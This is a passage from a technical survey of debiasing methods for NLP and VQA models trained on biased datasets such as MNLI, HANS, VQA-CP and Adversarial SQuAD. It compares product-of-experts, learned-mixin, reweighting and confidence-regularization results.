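where *b_y* is the probability that the bias-only model gives the correct label. On Indicator, the examples where the token is right get a weight of 0.2 and the others 0.9, which is a large difference. On Excluder, the bias-only model can rule out one label but cannot choose between the remaining two. It gives each of them a probability of 0.485, so 97% of the examples get a weight of 0.515. Multiplying nearly every example by the same number has almost no effect on training.

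The table follows 100 examples that open with "0". If the token carried no information, about a third of them would be entailments.

| Weight | Each of the 97 other examples | Each of the 3 entailments | Entailments' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 3% |
| 1 − *b_y* | 0.515 | 0.97 | 5.5% |
| 1 / *b_y* | 2.06 | 33.3 | 33.3% |

Clark and colleagues conclude that reweighting needs at least a few examples without the bias. But 3% of MNLI is more than 10,000 examples, and the last row shows that a different formula would give them enough weight. Zhang, Bai and colleagues used such a formula in *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets* (2019). Their model had to decide whether two questions from the website Quora were duplicates. The number of times each question appears in the dataset and the number of other questions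 paired with both of them predicted the answer. A classifier that used only these counts was right 79.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that the counts reflected how the dataset's creators had selected pairs. They weighted each pair by one divided by the probability that the creators were looking for a pair with its label, given the counts. When the labels are equally common, this weight equals 1 / *b_y*. They proved that the weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on data where the counts and the label are unrelated. The proof requires that the selection depended only on the counts and that every probability is above zero. When some probabilities are very small, a few examples dominate training. On Excluder, each of the three entailments would count 16 times as much as any other example.

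The product of experts scores 77.3% on Excluder because it uses the bias-only model's whole output, including the low probability for the excluded label. The combined prediction already rules that label out, so the main model gains nothing by learning to do the same. In the gradient, 97 examples push the entailment logit down by 0.03 each and three push it up by 0.97 each, so the two totals of 2.91 cancel.

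If the opening token never named the correct label, there would be no examples to upweight. Tsirigotis and colleagues created this situation with photographs of coloured objects, showing each shape in only some of the colours during training. With half of the shape and colour combinations missing, ordinary training reached 47.7% on a test set containing every combination, and Liu and colleagues' logit correction reached 45.0%. Tsirigotis and colleagues reached 80.5% with a similar correction, but they attribute the improvement to pretraining the network on the images without labels.

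### Why the product of experts overcompensates on Dependent

On Dependent, the bias-only model always assigns a probability of 0.79 to the label named by the opening token, because its input does not include the closing token. When the closing token is "1", that confidence is unfounded, and the main model, which does receive the closing token, can lower the training loss by cancelling the bias-only model's confidence.

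Suppose a hypothesis opens with "0" and closes with "1". The bias-only model gives entailment a probability of 0.79, and contradiction and neutral 0.105 each. Xiong and colleagues showed that the main model that minimises the loss gives each label a probability proportional to its justified probability divided by *b*, the bias-only model's probability for that label.

| Probabilities the sentences justify | Main model's probabilities | Product with the bias-only model |
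|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.06, 0.47, 0.47 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.54, 0.23, 0.23 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 |
| 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.01, 0.94, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 |

The combined prediction is right in every row, so the problem does not show up in the training loss. After training, the bias-only model is removed, but the main model still corrects for it. If the sentences favour each of the three labels equally often, with the strength shown in the last two rows, the main model gives the named label an average probability of 0.19, compared with a neutral 0.33. Clark and colleagues measured an average of 22.5% in the trained model when the closing token was "1".

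The same calculation predicts the opposite error when the closing token is "0". In that case, the label named by the opening token is correct 90% of the time, but the bias-only model gives it a probability of only 0.79, so the main model makes up the difference. With no clue from the sentences, the main model would give that label a probability of 0.54. This fits the test results, where the product of experts still scores 13 points higher with the cue intact than with random tokens.

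A bias-only model that read both tokens would avoid both errors. It would give the named label a probability of 0.90 or one third, whichever was correct, and line 3 of the derivation would hold because the sentences carry no further information about either token. Clark and colleagues withheld the closing token to imitate a case where people have described the bias incompletely.

### The learned-mixin and its entropy penalty

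The learned-mixin lets the main model decide how strongly the bias-only model should count on each example:

*p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) · log b)*.

Multiplying log *b* by *g* is the same as raising each of the bias-only model's probabilities to the power *g*. With *g* = 1, the formula is the ordinary product of experts. With *g* = 0, the bias-only model has no effect, and a value above 1 makes its prediction more extreme. The weight is computed as

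*g(x) = softplus(w · h)*, where *softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z)*.

Here *h* is the main model's last hidden layer for the example, and *w* is a vector learned along with the other parameters. The softplus function keeps *g* positive. A negative *g* would reverse the bias-only model's ranking of the labels, making its top label the least likely in the ensemble, and the main model would have to favour that label to compensate.

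On Dependent, *g* averaged 0.00 when the closing token was "1" and 1.91 when it was "0". When the opening token was unreliable, the main model gave the named label an average probability of 34.5%, close to the neutral one-third. Accuracy with random tokens rose from 71.9% to 75.8%. The learned weight of 1.91 is somewhat higher than the data justify, because it turns the bias-only model's 0.79 into 0.96, while a *g* of about 1.4 would give the correct 0.90.

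Minimizing the training loss does not guarantee a useful *g*, because a flexible enough main model can divide out the bias-only model's contribution and reach the same loss at any value of *g*. If *g* falls to zero, the main model learns the shortcut itself, as in ordinary training. That did not happen with the planted tokens, but *g* averaged only 0.13 and 0.25 in two of Clark and colleagues' question-answering experiments.

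They therefore added a penalty to the loss, and call the result learned-mixin +H:

*R = λ · H(softmax(g(x) · log b))*, where *H(z) = −Σ_j z_j log z_j*.

*H* is the entropy, which is highest when the probabilities are equal, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If *b* is (0.80, 0.10, 0.10), the entropy is 1.10 at *g* = 0, 0.64 at *g* = 1 and 0.16 at *g* = 2. The penalty therefore discourages a weight of zero, but it keeps falling as *g* grows, whether or not the bias-only model is right. If λ is too high, the bias-only model becomes overconfident in the ensemble, and the main model learns to contradict it.

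On the planted cues the penalty made little difference, adding 0.5 points on Indicator and 0.1 or less on the other two. Across all their experiments, Clark and colleagues used values of λ from 0.005 to 2.0. They chose these values by comparing scores on the test sets, because they had no other data with a similar change in the bias. They call this an important caveat, since the method is meant for people who have no examples of the data the model will later be used on.

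Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, left the penalty untuned, with λ at its default of 0.03 for MNLI. They trained BERT with a hypothesis-only model as the bias-only model and tested it on ordinary MNLI examples and on a "hard" subset that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. The learned-mixin lowered ordinary accuracy from 84.3% to 80.5% and raised accuracy on the hard subset from 76.8% to 79.2%. The simpler product of experts did better on both, with 83.5% and 79.8%.

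### Calibrating the bias-only model

As with the phrase planted in SNLI, a fully described cue still misleads the main model if the bias-only model is over- or underconfident. In Indicator, for example, the opening token matches the correct label 80% of the time. The middle column of the table shows what the main model learns at three levels of bias-only confidence, assuming the sentences give no clue to the label.

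| Bias-only model's probability for the named label | Main model's probability for that label | Lead the correct label needs on a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (underconfident) | 0.57 | 1.10 |
| 0.80 (calibrated) | 0.33 | 2.08 |
| 0.95 (overconfident) | 0.10 | 3.64 |

The last column follows Liu and colleagues in interpreting the loss as a margin. On a counterexample, the main model's logit for the correct label must exceed its logit for the named label by this amount just to produce a tie in the ensemble. The required margin is therefore too large when the bias-only model is overconfident and too small when it is underconfident.

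Xiong and colleagues' rescaling cannot fix the problem in Dependent. The label indicated by the opening token is correct 79% of the time, and the bias-only model gives that label a probability of 0.79, so the model is already calibrated over the whole dataset. But it is overconfident on the one-fifth of examples that end in "1" and underconfident on the rest, so any single adjustment that helps one group harms the other. The learned-mixin works because *g(x)* in effect calibrates each example separately, using information that the bias-only model lacks.

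Tsirigotis and colleagues use two fixed settings. A temperature, τ, divides the biased model's logits and so makes its probabilities flatter or sharper. The other setting, η, multiplies the log probabilities added to the main model's logits, like a *g* that is the same for every example. To get these log probabilities, they estimate from the training data how often each true label occurs with each of the biased model's predictions, and take the logs of those proportions instead of using the biased model's own probabilities. For the opening token in Indicator, the proportions would be 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10.

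They also propose a way to choose the settings without bias labels or the test set. They group held-out data by the true label and the biased model's prediction, then choose the settings with the best average accuracy across the groups. Groups where the label and prediction disagree contain the likely counterexamples, and they count as much as the others even if they are small. In tests on corrupted photographs, this score's correlation with accuracy on balanced test data was 0.82, but it was 0.69 when they trained the whole biased model on the labels. Such a model can fit the training set completely, and the score then measures little more than ordinary accuracy.

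Utama and colleagues measured the main model's own calibration on ordinary MNLI examples as the average gap between confidence and accuracy. BERT had a gap of 9.0 percentage points after ordinary training, 7.7 with a product of experts and 9.9 with the learned-mixin. Their own method lowered it to 5.4. They train a copy of the main model in the ordinary way, then make its predictions less confident wherever the bias-only model gives the correct label a high probability, and train the main model to reproduce these adjusted predictions. The main model therefore still learns from these examples, but with less certain targets.

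## Word overlap in natural language inference

He et al. and Clark et al. planted the cues described so far, so they knew exactly what to remove. Word overlap is a bias that crowd workers unintentionally left in MNLI. Researchers had described it in detail by February 2019, a few months before the first bias ensembles appeared, and several groups built bias-only models from that description.

### HANS and its three heuristics

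In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MNLI predict entailment whenever the premise contains the words of the hypothesis. They divided this suspected behavior into three heuristics, which are rules of thumb that often give the right label but are not valid inferences.

| Heuristic | What the premise supposedly entails | Premise and hypothesis where it fails |
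|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | Any complete phrase in its grammatical structure | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it. MNLI's training set has 2,158 pairs that support the lexical overlap heuristic and only 261 that contradict it. Even those 261 may do little to discourage the heuristic, because in 133 of them the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these pairs with a second shortcut about negation and keep the overlap heuristic.

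McCoy and colleagues then built HANS, a challenge set of 30,000 sentence pairs. They wrote ten templates for each heuristic, five where it gives the right label and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis for being implausible. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and predictions of neutral or contradiction count as non-entailment. Half the pairs are entailment, so a model that always predicts entailment scores 50%.

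The four models tested on HANS, including BERT, got nearly all the entailed pairs right but mostly scored below 10% on the others. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Crowd workers found HANS harder than MNLI and averaged 76%, but they did about equally well on the two labels (75% and 77%). Linguists scored 97%. The difficulty of the sentences therefore doesn't explain why the models' errors were so one-sided.

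The simplest remedy is to add training data. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates to MNLI, BERT did very well on HANS and kept its accuracy on MNLI (84.4%, compared with 84.1% before). It did not always generalize to templates held out of training. When the training data contained non-entailed passive sentences but no entailed ones, BERT got every entailed passive wrong, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means non-entailment. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that extra examples solve HANS easily, but they wanted to know how much a general description of the bias would help without them.

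### From the diagnosis to a bias-only model

Clark and colleagues used a linear classifier with five hand-made features as their bias-only model. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used a very small neural network with a similar set of features.

| Feature | Clark and colleagues | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Knowledge or tool required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hypothesis word is in the premise | Yes | Yes | The lexical overlap heuristic |
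| The hypothesis is a run of words from the premise | Yes | Yes | The subsequence heuristic |
| The hypothesis is a subtree of the premise's parse tree | No | Yes | The constituent heuristic and a parser |
| Amount of overlap | Share of hypothesis words found in the premise | Shared words divided by premise length | The idea that partial overlap also predicts the label |
| Similarity of word vectors | Average and maximum distance between closest words, using fastText vectors | Minimum, mean and maximum similarity, using BERT's vectors | The idea that a similar word can act like a repeated one, and pretrained vectors |

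The first three rows restate the definitions behind HANS. The last two extend them to ordinary MNLI pairs, which matters because the pairs McCoy and colleagues counted make up only 0.6% of the training set. None of the features encodes who did what to whom, so the bias-only model can learn little about the meaning of a sentence.

Word overlap helps separate entailment from neutral and contradiction, but does little to separate those two from each other. Clark and colleagues therefore made the bias-only model give neutral and contradiction equal probability. They also weighted its training data so that entailment counted as much as the other two labels together. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues gave neutral and contradiction the same weight in the bias-only model's loss.

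### Results with BERT

Both groups trained BERT on MNLI and tested it on HANS. In the table, Clark and colleagues' HANS scores are averages over eight runs, and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' scores are averages over four. The last two columns show scores averaged across the three heuristics.

| Training method | MNLI | HANS | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clark and colleagues** | | | | |
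| Ordinary training | 84.2% | 62.4% | 98.4% | 26.4% |
| Reweighting | 83.5% | 69.2% | 77.7% | 60.6% |
| Product of experts | 83.0% | 67.9% | 64.7% | 71.2% |
| Learned-mixin | 84.3% | 64.0% | 98.1% | 29.9% |
| Learned-mixin +H | 84.0% | 66.2% | 96.1% | 36.2% |
| **Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues** | | | | |
| Ordinary training | 84.5% | 61.9% | 98.4% | 25.4% |
| Product of experts | 84.2% | 66.3% | 96.0% | 36.6% |
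| Debiased focal loss | 84.0% | 69.3% | 90.0% | 48.5% |

The two product-of-experts models have similar overall scores but make different errors. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' model still predicts entailment for most pairs. Clark and colleagues' model does better on non-entailed pairs than on entailed ones. On the lexical overlap examples, it gets 81.3% of the non-entailed pairs right but only 53.7% of the entailed ones, so it has lost much of its ability to recognise entailment.

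Balancing the bias-only model's training data may explain part of this. When a pair's features are uninformative, a bias-only model trained on balanced data gives entailment a probability of 0.50 and the other two labels 0.25 each. The three labels are equally common in MNLI, so the combined prediction should be one third for each. The main model can achieve that only by giving entailment 0.20 and the others 0.40 each, and it keeps this tilt against entailment after the bias-only model is removed. Reweighting has a milder version of the same problem, since among pairs with uninformative features, entailed pairs get a weight of 0.50 and the rest get 0.75.

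Reweighting failed on the planted Excluder cue because nearly every example got the same weight. Word overlap is closer to the Indicator cue. The bias-only model gets many examples right and some clearly wrong, so the weights differ enough to affect training. Clark and colleagues noticed large differences between runs and suspected that the more complicated ensembles made training less stable. The learned-mixin changed BERT very little, and the entropy penalty, which discourages the main model from ignoring the bias-only model, raised its score on non-entailed pairs only to 36.2%.

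### Debiased focal loss and end-to-end training

The best result in Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' experiments came from a form of reweighting that they call debiased focal loss:

*L = −(1/N) · Σ (1 − b_y)^γ · log p_y*

The sum runs over the *N* training examples. As before, *b_y* and *p_y* are the probabilities that the bias-only model and the main model give to the correct label. The equation in the paper omits the minus sign. Without it, training would lower the loss by making the correct label less likely.

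The exponent γ controls how strongly the loss discounts easy examples. Setting γ = 0 gives the ordinary loss, and γ = 1 gives Clark and colleagues' reweighting. If the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 on one example and 0.10 on another, the second example counts 9 times as much as the first at γ = 1 and 81 times as much at γ = 2. The debiased version discounts examples according to the bias-only model's confidence in the correct label, whereas the original focal loss, from object detection, uses the classifier's own confidence.

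Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used γ = 2 throughout, which gave the 69.3% in the table. They also tried five values and selected γ = 3, which gave the best HANS accuracy, 72.0%, but lowered MNLI accuracy to 82.8%. Like Clark and colleagues' entropy penalty, this value was chosen using the test set, so 69.3% is a better guide to how the method performs when no such data is available for tuning.

They train end-to-end, with the bias-only model and the main model learning at the same time. At each step, the bias-only model predicts the label from its features, and its cross-entropy loss updates its parameters. A second loss, either the product of experts or the debiased focal loss, updates the main model. The two models may share components, such as the sentence encoder, so the researchers stop the bias-only model's loss from changing any shared parameters. Otherwise, that loss would train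 the main model to represent the bias.

This saves a separate training stage and means that the bias-only model is still learning when the main model begins to use its predictions. Until those predictions become informative, the main model trains as usual. The two groups' results do not show whether this affects accuracy, because the groups also used different features and classifiers.

### How closely the bias-only model has to match the test

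For MNLI, He and colleagues used the same three bias-only models as in their SNLI experiments. They report F1 scores on HANS. For non-entailment, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's non-entailment predictions that are right) and recall (the share of non-entailed pairs that it labels correctly). A model that always answers entailment gets an F1 of 0 for non-entailment and 66.7 for entailment. The table gives accuracy on MNLI and F1 for non-entailment on each part of HANS.

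| Main model and bias-only model | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, none | 84.5% | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 |
| BERT, hypothesis only | 84.3% | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 |
| BERT, bag of words | 82.1% | 75.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 |
| BERT, hand-made features | 81.7% | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 |
| DA, none | 72.2% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| DA, hypothesis only | 68.6% | 1.7 | 5.5 | 8.4 |
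| DA, bag of words | 56.3% | 7.2 | 9.6 | 9.1 |
| DA, hand-made features | 58.8% | 27.1 | 44.9 | 48.3 |
| ESIM, none | 78.1% | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| ESIM, hypothesis only | 75.0% | 10.5 | 16.3 | 29.3 |
| ESIM, bag of words | 68.8% | 14.4 | 20.1 | 22.7 |
| ESIM, hand-made features | 68.9% | 19.6 | 39.4 | 48.3 |

The hand-crafted features capture this bias most precisely. On HANS, the bias-only model that uses them predicts entailment for every example. These features gave the best result in eight of the nine comparisons, and BERT's F1 for entailment also improved on all three parts of HANS.

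The exception is BERT on lexical overlap, where debiasing with the hypothesis-only model worked best. It is hard to attribute this to removing overlap bias, because a classifier that isn't given the premise has no information about how many words the two sentences share. Karimi Mahabadi et al. found no benefit on HANS from a hypothesis-only model. He et al. report a single score for each combination, and BERT's results on this part of HANS vary greatly from run to run. DRiFt's longer training may also have helped.

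A bias-only model that precisely captures one form of the overlap bias can still miss another. He and colleagues also ran a stress test that adds an irrelevant phrase such as "true is true" to a sentence pair, which lowers the overlap without changing the label. A model that treats low overlap as evidence against entailment will therefore miss entailments. BERT's F1 for entailment on this test was 19.2 after ordinary training, 15.0 after debiasing with the hand-made features, and 27.5 after debiasing with the hypothesis-only model. He and colleagues suspect that the added phrases also confuse models in other ways, so the test may measure more than reliance on overlap.

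### The cost on ordinary examples

Debiasing with the hand-made features lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by 2.8 points and DA's by 13.4. As on SNLI, accuracy falls partly because the models stop using a shortcut that works on the ordinary test data, and partly because they learn less from the easy examples.

Utama and colleagues trained a BERT model with a product of experts and overlap features, and found that its drop in MNLI accuracy came mostly from examples that the bias-only model could solve. When they kept the bias-only model in the ensemble at test time, MNLI accuracy returned to the level of ordinary BERT, but HANS accuracy fell back to its original level. The main model had relied on the bias-only model for part of the task during training, and the bias-only model is normally removed at test time.

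Clark and colleagues suggest that an ideal method would make the main model solve the easy examples too, but without relying on the bias. They expect this to require controlling how the model reaches its answer on each example, which a loss computed from its outputs does not do.

### Confidence regularization

Utama and colleagues' reply to this problem is confidence regularization, the method that also improved BERT's calibration. An ordinarily trained copy of the main model, the teacher, supplies the training targets, and the method flattens them on examples that the bias-only model gets right. Here the bias-only model uses the overlap features, and β is the probability that it gives to the correct label. If the teacher gives label *j* a probability of *t_j*, the flattened probability is

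*s_j = t_j^(1−β) / Σ_k t_k^(1−β)*.

The teacher's probabilities stay the same when β is 0 and all approach one third as β approaches 1. The table shows this for a teacher that gives the three labels probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05.

| β | Target for the main model |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.89, 0.06, 0.06 |
| 0.30 | 0.79, 0.10, 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.47, 0.26, 0.26 |

Even at β = 0.80, the correct label remains the most likely one, so the main model still learns to choose it, but overlap alone no longer justifies a confident answer. The method has no setting to tune, which is useful when nobody has examples of the data the model will be used on.

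The method depends on a good teacher. The main model learns from the teacher's probabilities, and the correct label affects them only through β. β is low on counterexamples, so if the teacher gets one wrong, the wrong answer passes to the main model almost unchanged.

| Training method | MNLI matched test set | HANS (standard deviation over five runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.6% | 61.1% (1.1) |
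| Product of experts | 83.0% | 69.2% (2.6) |
| Confidence regularization | 84.7% | 69.1% (1.2) |

Confidence regularization thus gained as much on HANS as the product of experts, without the loss on MNLI. The learned-mixin reached 64.9% on HANS. Part of confidence regularization's gain does not come from the bias-only model, since training a second BERT on the teacher's unaltered probabilities already raised HANS accuracy to 64.4%. A version that used the flattened probabilities only to weight the examples reached 65.3%, so the full method needs both components.

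The method did less well at identifying duplicate Quora questions. The challenge set for this task, PAWS, contains pairs of questions that use nearly the same words but are mostly not duplicates.

| Training method | Quora duplicates | PAWS duplicates | PAWS non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.4% | 96.9% | 9.8% |
| Product of experts | 80.8% | 71.0% | 49.9% |
| Confidence regularization | 85.0% | 91.0% | 19.8% |

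Here each method gains accuracy on non-duplicates but loses it on duplicates. Utama and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the training data. Overlap features alone solve almost 80% of the Quora examples, and the bias-only model is correct with confidence above 0.8 on 53% of them, compared with 12% in MNLI. Most of the targets are therefore nearly flat, and the main model learns little from them. When the researchers added 2,500 PAWS examples to the training set, confidence regularization reached 77.1% on the rest of PAWS, compared with 71.6% for ordinary training. The method works best when the data already contains enough counterexamples.

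### Differences between training runs

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the final classification layer. On MNLI, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs in HANS, the scores ranged from 5% to 55%, and on pairs that swap subject and object they ranged from 0% to 66%.

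MNLI contains so few counterexamples that models with different strategies can fit it equally well. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that found the 100 models fall into two groups. One group uses syntax with some success, and the other treats a sentence much like an unordered bag of words. The groups occupy separate basins of the loss landscape, so gradually changing one model's parameters into those of a model in the other group would raise the loss along the way. Small random differences early in training can therefore determine which strategy a model learns, and its MNLI accuracy does not show which one it learned.

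Two single runs, one with a bias ensemble and one without, can differ by tens of points on a part of HANS for reasons unrelated to the method. Averaging several runs reduces this variation, and the three groups that did so found that ordinary BERT scored between 61.1% and 62.4% on HANS as a whole. But someone who trains one model for practical use gets only one run, and needs a challenge set to find out how that model behaves.

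### Word overlap in recent models

In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava tried to do without the expert diagnosis. They had a language model read MNLI examples without their labels and propose surface patterns as short programs. They used statistical tests to select the patterns that predicted a label, then tested BERT on edited sentences to see which of those patterns it relied on. The procedure found both word overlap and negation. Retraining a model's final layer on data balanced for the confirmed patterns raised HANS accuracy by up to 12.6 points. Researchers have written about these two biases since 2018 and 2019, so the language model may have read about them in its training data. Rediscovering them is therefore weaker evidence than finding an unknown bias would be.

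Explicitly giving a model each sentence's structure does not necessarily remove the problem. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) describes models that received only a graph of each sentence's meaning, which records who does what to whom. These models favoured entailment more than models trained on the text of MNLI did, possibly because the graphs of two sentences with the same words also share many elements.

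Training can also use a description of a bias without a bias-only model. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, tested this on a different shortcut. Llama 3.1 8B had to choose among five diagnoses for a synthetic patient. Some cases included an early suggestion, which was right in 70% of the training cases that had one and always wrong in the test. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored 65.8% without suggestions and 37.0% with them. The researchers then added two instructions during training. One was to treat suggestions as hypotheses, not evidence, and the other described the misleading strategy. The loss rewarded the correct diagnosis under the first instruction and penalised it under the second. Accuracy in the test, where neither instruction was given, rose to 68.2% without suggestions and 45.2%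 with them, so the misleading suggestions still had a large effect.

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) tested Gemma 3 1B, a chat model, with a few worked examples in the prompt. The model scored 52.3%, and strengthening some of its internal components that process sentence structure raised this to 54.9%. Relying on word overlap and guessing both produce an overall score near 50%, so the score does not show which the model is doing. Gemma 3 1B is also far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so its score does not indicate how those systems handle word overlap.

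## Question answering over images and text

The bias-only models for word overlap were based on the same description of the bias that McCoy and colleagues had used to build HANS. Clark and colleagues also tested their ensembles on three question-answering datasets, one with questions about photographs and two with questions about written passages. For these datasets, the bias-only model and the test have even more in common.

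### Question types in VQA-CP

In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives a photograph and a question about it, and picks an answer from a fixed list of a thousand or more. The most widely used dataset, VQA v2, has 1.1 million examples based on 200,000 photographs. It pairs each question with two photographs that have different answers, to make guessing harder. A model that sees only the question still gets about 44% right, because many questions have a usual answer, such as "yellow" for the color of a banana.

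In 2018 Agrawal and colleagues rearranged VQA v2 to expose models that guess in this way. They grouped the examples by question type and answer, then divided the groups between a new training set and a new test set. There are 65 question types, each defined by opening words such as "How many" or "What color is". The new dataset is called VQA-CP v2, for "changing priors". For questions that start with "What sport", the most common answer is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set.

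Clark and colleagues' bias-only model takes only the question type as input. Their main model is a then popular network, often called UpDn, that detects objects in the photograph and weights them by relevance to the question.

| Training method | Accuracy on VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39.2% |
| Reweighting | 40.1% |
| Product of experts | 39.9% |
| Learned-mixin | 48.7% |
| Learned-mixin +H | 52.1% |

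The product of experts gained less than a point, probably for the same reason it failed on the planted Dependent cue, where the bias-only model captured only half of the bias. The question type also captures only part of the bias. Suppose "no" is the right answer to 60% of all questions that begin "Is this a", but to 90% of those that then name an animal. The bias-only model gives "no" a probability of 0.60 in both cases. To bring the product up to 0.90 on the animal questions, the main model has to give "no" a probability of 0.86 itself. It therefore learns most of the shortcut and keeps it after the bias-only model is removed. In the learned-mixin, the main model also learns a weight *g* for the bias-only model on each example. A weight of 5.4 turns 0.60 into 0.90, so the main model's own prediction doesn't have to favor "no".

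The weights in the trained models did vary this much between questions of the same type.

| Question (correct answer) | Usual answer for the type | *g*, learned-mixin | *g*, learned-mixin +H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a black bear? (no) | no | 4.65 | 5.96 |
| Is this a photo or painting? (painting) | no | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| How many animals? (2) | 2 | 5.61 | 5.89 |
| How many birds? (17) | 2 | 0.17 | 1.95 |

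Over the whole test set, the rank correlation between *g* and the bias-only model's expected accuracy was 0.77, so the learned weight captured some of what the researchers had left out of their description of the bias.

The learned weight *g* may also have absorbed some real evidence. The main model computes *g* from the photograph as well as the question, so a photograph of two animals can raise the weight on the usual answer "2" instead of the main model's own probability for it. Because the weight is removed after training, a main model trained this way would lean away from usual answers. This helps on VQA-CP, where the usual answers from training are often wrong in the test.

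The question type also contains legitimate information. A "How many" question calls for a number, and a main model trained against the question type gets less training signal for learning this. In a 2020 follow-up, Clark and colleagues proposed that the weaker model should only rule out answers at test time, namely those to which it assigns an extremely low probability. The main model then chooses among the rest.

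### RUBi

Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, developed a related method for the same dataset. Their bias-only model reads the whole question and produces a mask for the main model's scores:

*masked scores = f(v, q) ⊙ σ(m(q))*

Here *f(v, q)* is the main model's list of raw scores for photograph *v* and question *q*, with one score per answer, and *m(q)* is the list from the question-only network. The sigmoid function σ maps each number in *m(q)* to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies these values by the main model's scores, answer by answer, to produce the masked scores. Training then applies the softmax and the cross-entropy loss to the masked scores.

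In the paper's example, the question is what color a banana is, and the mask is 0.8 for "yellow" and lower for the other colors. If the banana is yellow, the mask raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.80 to 0.94, and the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06. If the banana is green, the mask lowers the probability of "green", and the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20. The main model therefore learns less from yellow bananas and more from green ones, as it would with a product of experts.

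A product of experts adds the two models' raw scores, whereas RUBi multiplies the main model's score by a number below 1. This shrinks a positive score but raises a negative one towards zero, so a low mask value does not always make an answer less likely. Even so, accuracy fell by more than 7 points when Cadene and colleagues replaced multiplication with addition.

As in Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' end-to-end method, the two models train together, and the question-only network's own loss does not update their shared question encoder.

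With the RUBi paper's own main model, RUBi raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 38.5% to 47.1%, averaged over five runs. With training and testing on ordinary VQA v2 instead, RUBi lowered accuracy from 63.1% to 61.2%. The gain on VQA-CP v2 varied widely by question type. Accuracy rose from 42.9% to 68.7% on yes/no questions and from 12.8% to 20.3% on number questions, but stayed at 43.2% on all other questions. With UpDn as the main model, overall accuracy rose from 39.7% to 44.2%, while accuracy on the other questions fell from 46.1% to 39.6%.

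### Distractor sentences and missing answer types

SQuAD is a dataset of questions about written passages, and each answer is a stretch of words from the passage. Models trained on it tend to look for the sentence that shares the most words with the question. Jia and Liang exploited this in 2017 to create Adversarial SQuAD, which adds a distractor sentence to each passage. The distractor closely resembles the question and contains a plausible answer, but differs in a few key details, so it does not answer the question.

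Clark and colleagues compared two bias-only models for this dataset. The first scores each sentence by its TF-IDF similarity to the question, a measure of shared words that gives rare words more weight. Every word in a sentence gets the same score, so the model can pick out a sentence but not an answer within it. The second model leaves pronouns and numbers out of the comparison because the distractors never contain a pronoun or number from the question.

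The table gives F1 scores, which here measure how closely the words of the predicted answer match those of the correct answer. The first figure is for Adversarial SQuAD, and the one in parentheses is for ordinary SQuAD.

| Training method | TF-IDF | TF-IDF without pronouns and numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 42.5 (80.6) | 42.5 (80.6) |
| Reweighting | 42.7 (80.5) | 41.6 (80.6) |
| Product of experts | 44.4 (78.2) | 47.2 (78.6) |
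| Learned-mixin | 42.0 (80.5) | 42.3 (80.4) |
| Learned-mixin +H | 48.3 (74.1) | 51.8 (75.9) |

With the entropy penalty, the filtered model gained 9.3 points on Adversarial SQuAD and lost 4.7 on ordinary SQuAD. The unfiltered model gained 5.8 and lost 6.5.

The filter probably helps because it lets the main model learn to use shared numbers as a clue. If a question mentions 1998, the sentence with the true answer may mention 1998 too, but the distractor will not, so the clue is reliable on this test. A bias-only model that counts shared numbers discourages the main model from using it. The filter therefore reflects knowledge of how Jia and Liang wrote their distractors, and someone who knew only that SQuAD models rely on shared words would have had no reason to add it.

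The learned-mixin had no effect on this dataset without the penalty, because *g* stayed close to zero. Adding the penalty raised *g* to an average of 5.16 for the filtered version. Clark and colleagues attribute this high value to the weakness of the bias-only model, which gives a whole sentence the same score.

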